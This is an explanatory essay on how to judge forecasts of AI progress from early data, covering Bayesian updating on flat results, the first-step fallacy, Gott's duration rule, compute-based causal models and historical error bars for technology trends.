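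| Year | Success rate | Expected successes that year | Chance of no success in any test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.02 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.2 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.32% | 0.8 | 22% |
| 6 | 0.64% | 1.5 | 5% |
| 7 | 1.28% | 3.1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 25 | practically zero |

The last column also gives the likelihood ratio of the claim against the view that the systems have no ability and aren't improving. Zeros up to year 3 are barely evidence against the claim, zeros up to year 6 are serious evidence against it, and ten years of zeros refute it.

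Someone who still expects exponential growth could explain flat early data by assuming that the rate started lower. But if the rate doubles every year, a tenfold lower start delays growth by only 3.3 years, so the assumed start must fall another tenfold for every further 3.3 years of flat data. A forecaster who changes the starting level after every flat year is no longer making predictions.

A forecaster who is unsure of the starting level can use Bayes' rule to decide how much flat data should lower belief in exponential growth. Suppose the forecaster gives even odds that a rate is doubling every year and thinks that, if it is, the starting level could be anything from 0.0001 to 1 percent, with equal chances on a log scale. That range covers 13.3 doublings, and each year in which the rate stays below 1 percent rules out one more of them. Belief in the exponential falls from 50 percent to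 38 percent after five such years and 20 percent after ten. If the range has no lower end, flat data never reduce the belief, but the forecaster also can't predict when the rate will reach any given level.

In METR's time-horizon data, the longest horizon was 320 minutes in November 2025, and the trend of one doubling every 196 days implied about 19 hours a year later. If the record had stayed at 320 minutes, the trend would have been 3.6 times too high by November 2026 and 13 times too high a year after that. Single horizon estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two, so one flat year would have counted against the trend, and two would have come close to refuting it.

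### Early success on the wrong path

A forecaster can correctly see that a technology is improving but misjudge where it leads. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) says that people who see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area often assume that the field is that much closer to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon.

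An early success is evidence that an approach will work only if that success would have been less likely for an approach that was going to fail. A monkey climbing a tree is not evidence that trees lead to the moon, because monkeys would climb trees either way, which makes the likelihood ratio one.

In the history of AI, early commercial success was a poor guide to which approach was on the better path. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two early schools, one that used logic and treated the mind as a manipulator of symbols, and one that used statistics and took the brain as its model. In the 1980s the logic school produced "expert systems", which applied rules written by human specialists. Companies adopted them, but they failed in situations the rules didn't cover, and enthusiasm collapsed. The other school developed neural networks, and in 1958 the US Navy expected a simple one to lead to a machine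 that could walk, talk and reproduce itself. By Mitchell's account, neural networks then remained a backwater until around 2010. The leading AI systems now use them.

Mitchell's list of supposed first steps included the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She was right to doubt the first two, whose methods have little in common with today's leading systems. But models of the same general type as GPT-3, with far more training and added reasoning, now pass 41.3 percent of the Remote Labor Index and complete software tasks that take a person about a week. Driverless taxis, which she cited as a broken promise for 2020, reached several American cities a few years late.

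In 2025, Bergstrom and West restated the objection in *The First-Step Fallacy*. They mocked the idea that language models "can't do math yet" but would surely improve, and expected developers to run into serious trouble soon as they ran out of human writing to train on. But language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad later that year, and AI has since solved famous open problems. The shortage of text didn't stop progress either, partly because companies began training models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

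They had better grounds for doubting the forecast they quoted from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 the best agent still failed 59 percent of freelance projects, and when METR's staff asked AI to design tests, they found none of them useful. Mitchell had said that a lack of common sense was the likely obstacle, and this kind of weak judgement may be part of what she meant.

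*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* makes the current version of the argument, that success on benchmarks doesn't by itself amount to general intelligence. This is correct, and a good reason to distrust inferences from one to the other. It matters less to someone who wants to know whether AI can do paid work, because the Remote Labor Index tests paid work directly. Since 2021, the argument has also been a poor basis for predicting that progress would stall.

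The opposite mistake is to assume that AI will only get better at what it already does. Erdil's example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which leaves out question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics. Frey and Osborne made a similar mistake in 2013, when they judged which jobs computers could take by asking whether a programmer could spell out every step, just as neural networks were making that unnecessary. Erdil concludes that extending a trend works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and badly for tasks it can't yet do.

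### Assuming that a trend will last as long again

Even when a forecast has the right growth path, growth stops at some point, and the data seldom show when. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people who know nothing about a trend's causes should by default expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote in 2026, and puts the chance that it ends within another two years at 22 percent.

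The figure comes from a simple argument. Suppose you come across a process at a random moment, so that the share of its life already over, *X*, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The time remaining is at least *Y* times the present age whenever *X* is no more than 1/(1 + *Y*). Therefore

chance of lasting at least *Y* times its present age again = 1/(1 + *Y*).

For two more years after seven, *Y* is 2/7. The chance of lasting that long is 7/9, or 78 percent, which leaves 22 percent.

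The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published this rule in 1993, and Caves (2008) argued against it in *Predicting future duration from present age*. In an earlier article with the same title, Caves described how Gott thought of the rule at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. Gott gave a 50% chance that the wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it came down 20 years later.

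Caves objects that the argument holds only for someone who doesn't know how old the thing is. Once you know its age, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last. If *S*(*t*) is the share that last at least a time *t*, the chance that something of age *t* lasts at least *Y* times as long again is *S*((1 + *Y*)*t*)/*S*(*t*). This equals Gott's answer only if *S*(*t*) falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which means the process has no typical lifetime. People do have a typical lifetime, so the rule fails badly for them. It would give a 90-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 180.

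Knowing even a little about the mechanism can improve on Gott's rule. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and the rule gave them a 10 percent chance of winning by 2005. Assuming they had the same 1-in-30 chance each year as any other team gives 26 percent. They won in 2005, though a single win isn't enough to tell which figure was better.

AI progress also has some known time scales, which the rule leaves out. Investment in AI hardware has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would exceed world economic output within a decade.

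The 22 percent also depends on choices the rule doesn't settle. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI found that growth in its capabilities index sped up around April 2024, so by his rule the current trend was only two years old when he wrote.

| Assumption | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|
| Trend began in 2017, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 18% |
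| Trend began in 2019 | 22% |
| Trend began with the speed-up of 2024 | 50% |
| Trend began in 2019, rule applied to the average | 40% |

The last row uses the rule as stated in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which defines it by the mean remaining life instead of the median. If the mean equals the present age, the chance of surviving is inversely proportional to the square of the total duration, which here gives (7/9)², or 60 percent. Alexander's phrase "on average" suggests the mean, but his 22 percent uses the median. Under either version, "ending" could mean that progress speeds up.

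Alexander says that understanding the causes is better than using the rule, which he offers to people who distrust causal models. Because the rule can give anything from 18 to 50 percent, it is mainly useful for showing that the claim "this must stop soon" needs a reason.

In a follow-up, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he applies the rule to the first-step objection. Suppose language models are the wrong path and human-level AI needs an advance as large as the one that produced them, which came nine years ago. Under the rule, there is an even chance of another such advance within nine years. For a 25 percent chance, 1/(1 + *Y*) must be 0.75, so *Y* is 1/3 and the wait is three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which is 16 years old, the wait for a 25 percent chance is about five years. Human-level AI would therefore not be remote even if language models were the wrong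 path. But this assumes that one more advance would be enough, and it estimates the time between advances from a single gap. By Alexander's timeline, 43 years separated multi-layer neural networks from modern deep learning.

### Modelling the causes

A causal model can account for an expected slowdown that a simple trend leaves out. Whitfill and colleagues modeled time horizons as growing in proportion to computing power. They used OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the slower rate would then continue. In their model, the first AI system with a one-month horizon at 50 percent success arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years.

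The delay is longer at 80 percent because that milestone is further away:

delay = doublings left when the slowdown begins × extra time per doubling.

Horizons at 80 percent success are four to six times shorter, so they need 2 to 2.6 more doublings to reach a month. Those doublings account for the extra three years of delay, so the slowdown adds 1.2 to 1.5 years for each extra doubling.

This formula also shows why the dates are now outdated. In November 2026 the horizon was about a work week and doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach a month in mid-2027 at 50 percent success and in early 2028 at 80 percent. A slowdown in 2028 would therefore delay few, if any, of the doublings needed to reach a month, though it could still delay later milestones by years.

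Recent progress also casts doubt on the model's main assumption, that computing power alone determines how fast time horizons grow, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes its results, since halving the growth of computing power still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent without them.

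A causal model can forecast abilities that have no trend to extend. Erdil's method starts from the human brain, which shows that an efficient learning algorithm exists. He estimates that evolution can't have used more than about 10^45 computing operations to find it, and that AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 by early 2025. He treats every order of magnitude between the developers' total and 10^45 as equally likely to be the one where they succeed. If their total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the 15 orders of magnitude above 10^30, which gives them a 20 percent chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be well above 10 percent, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

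The equal spacing is a guess, much like the assumption behind Gott's rule. The advantage of such a model is that people can check its parts separately. For example, they would see slower spending on computing in a company's accounts before it affected time horizons.

### Do lists of obstacles make people too pessimistic?

Anyone who models causes has to ask what could stop the trend. Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, named five obstacles: computing power, algorithms, data, the slow pace of experiments, and the unpredictability of the world. He expected AI to level off within about a factor of ten of human knowledge. Data mattered most in his argument because models needed exponentially more of it for steady gains, and developers were already using much of the best text.

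In a reply, Thomas Larsen pointed out that this relationship describes one kind of algorithm. People learn from far less text than language models do, so better algorithms must be possible. Hartmann conceded that the part about algorithms was his weakest.

Since then, the longest time horizon has gone from about five minutes to about a week. Hartmann's main claim was that AI would not improve itself into superintelligence in a sudden runaway, and it hasn't. But anyone who used his obstacles to predict the next three years would have expected far too little progress. He argued that a single constraint is enough to end exponential growth, which is true if nobody can get around the constraint, but we can't use that argument to predict when growth will end.

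People who expect a trend to continue say that the method behind a trend often runs out, as critics predicted, but then something unexpected replaces it and the quantity people care about keeps growing. Forecasters can see obstacles in advance but usually can't see the ways around them, so a careful list of obstacles tends to make the future look worse than it turns out to be.

Critics of extrapolating exponential trends point out that growth can slow or stall for years. Spain's economy grew by more than 3 percent a year in the decade before 2008, then took about nine years to regain its earlier peak. World population growth has been slowing since the 1960s. Even if a new method always arrives eventually, nobody can say how long progress will stay flat before it does, and AI research has been through two long "winters" of lost funding and interest. Defenders of extrapolation answer that these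 winters are hard to see in a chart of computer chess performance.

Physical limits are usually too far away to help predict when exponential growth will stop. A population of 1,000 people growing by 0.9 percent a year would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years. That growth has to stop, but the calculation doesn't show whether it will stop this century.

Both sides give some weight to the curve and some to the obstacles. To find the right balance, someone would have to collect obstacles that people named in advance and count how many stopped a trend when expected. Hartmann's list is weak evidence for the optimists because it is only one case.

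### Error bars from past technologies

*How predictable is technological progress* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) measured how far simple trends missed when used to forecast technology costs. For each past year in its data, the paper fitted a trend to the six most recent years of costs and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The forecasts used no information about why costs rose or fell. Some trends broke, and the measured errors include those breaks, but they were not frequent or severe enough to make the forecasts useless.

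Unlucky years tended to cluster, which roughly doubled the average squared error compared with the simple formula given earlier. This clustering greatly raises the risk of a bad outcome. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10 percent a year up to 2013, with yearly shocks of about 15 percent. If that trend continued for the 17 years to 2030, the natural logarithm of the price would fall by 1.7, which is an 82 percent fall in price. When Farmer and Lafond allow for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1.03, and there is a 5 percent chance that modules cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With independent shocks, the standard deviation would be 0.76 and the chance would be 1.3 percent.

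The method has an optimistic bias. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Their error bars therefore suit technologies already known to be improving. Progress was also slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years. Checking the forecast with a second method offers little protection against such errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that forecasts based on time and on total production usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

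Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. DNA sequencing improved fastest in the sample, with its cost falling by 0.84 a year in natural logarithms and shocks of 0.83. On the same scale, time horizons that double every seven months rise by 1.19 a year. If time horizons are as erratic as sequencing costs, a forecast from seven years of data will typically be wrong by a factor of 2.4 after one year and nearly five after two. The trend implies 11-fold growth over two years, but with errors that large, there would be about a 7 percent chance of no growth.

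The past year fits these error bars. The long-run trend implied a horizon of about 19 hours in November 2026, and the measured horizon was about 40 hours, roughly twice as long. Nobody has shown that AI capabilities behave like technology costs, but error bars this wide are more realistic than a single line on a log scale.

### A procedure for reading early data

1. Choose a measure without a ceiling, such as hours of work or dollars earned, or convert a bounded score to log-odds. If the score is zero, look for a finer measure, such as partial credit or success over many attempts.

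2. Count the doublings in the data instead of the years. With fewer than two, leave the odds between linear and exponential growth almost where they were. The record time horizon has risen from two seconds to about 40 hours, or 16 doublings, so a straight line is out of the question, but a ceiling isn't.

3. Fit several curves, including at least one that speeds up and one that levels off. For each, write down a level, a date and a margin of error, so that a flat result can count against it.

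4. Wait for new data and compare them with each prediction. Multiply the odds between the curves by the likelihood ratio. If every curve missed by more than its margin, the margins were too narrow.

5. Measure the slowest part separately. In AI research, this could be the time people spend checking code or the computing power available for experiments. In the wider economy, it could be the share of physical tasks that machines can do. If that part isn't improving, Amdahl's law gives the most that progress elsewhere can achieve.
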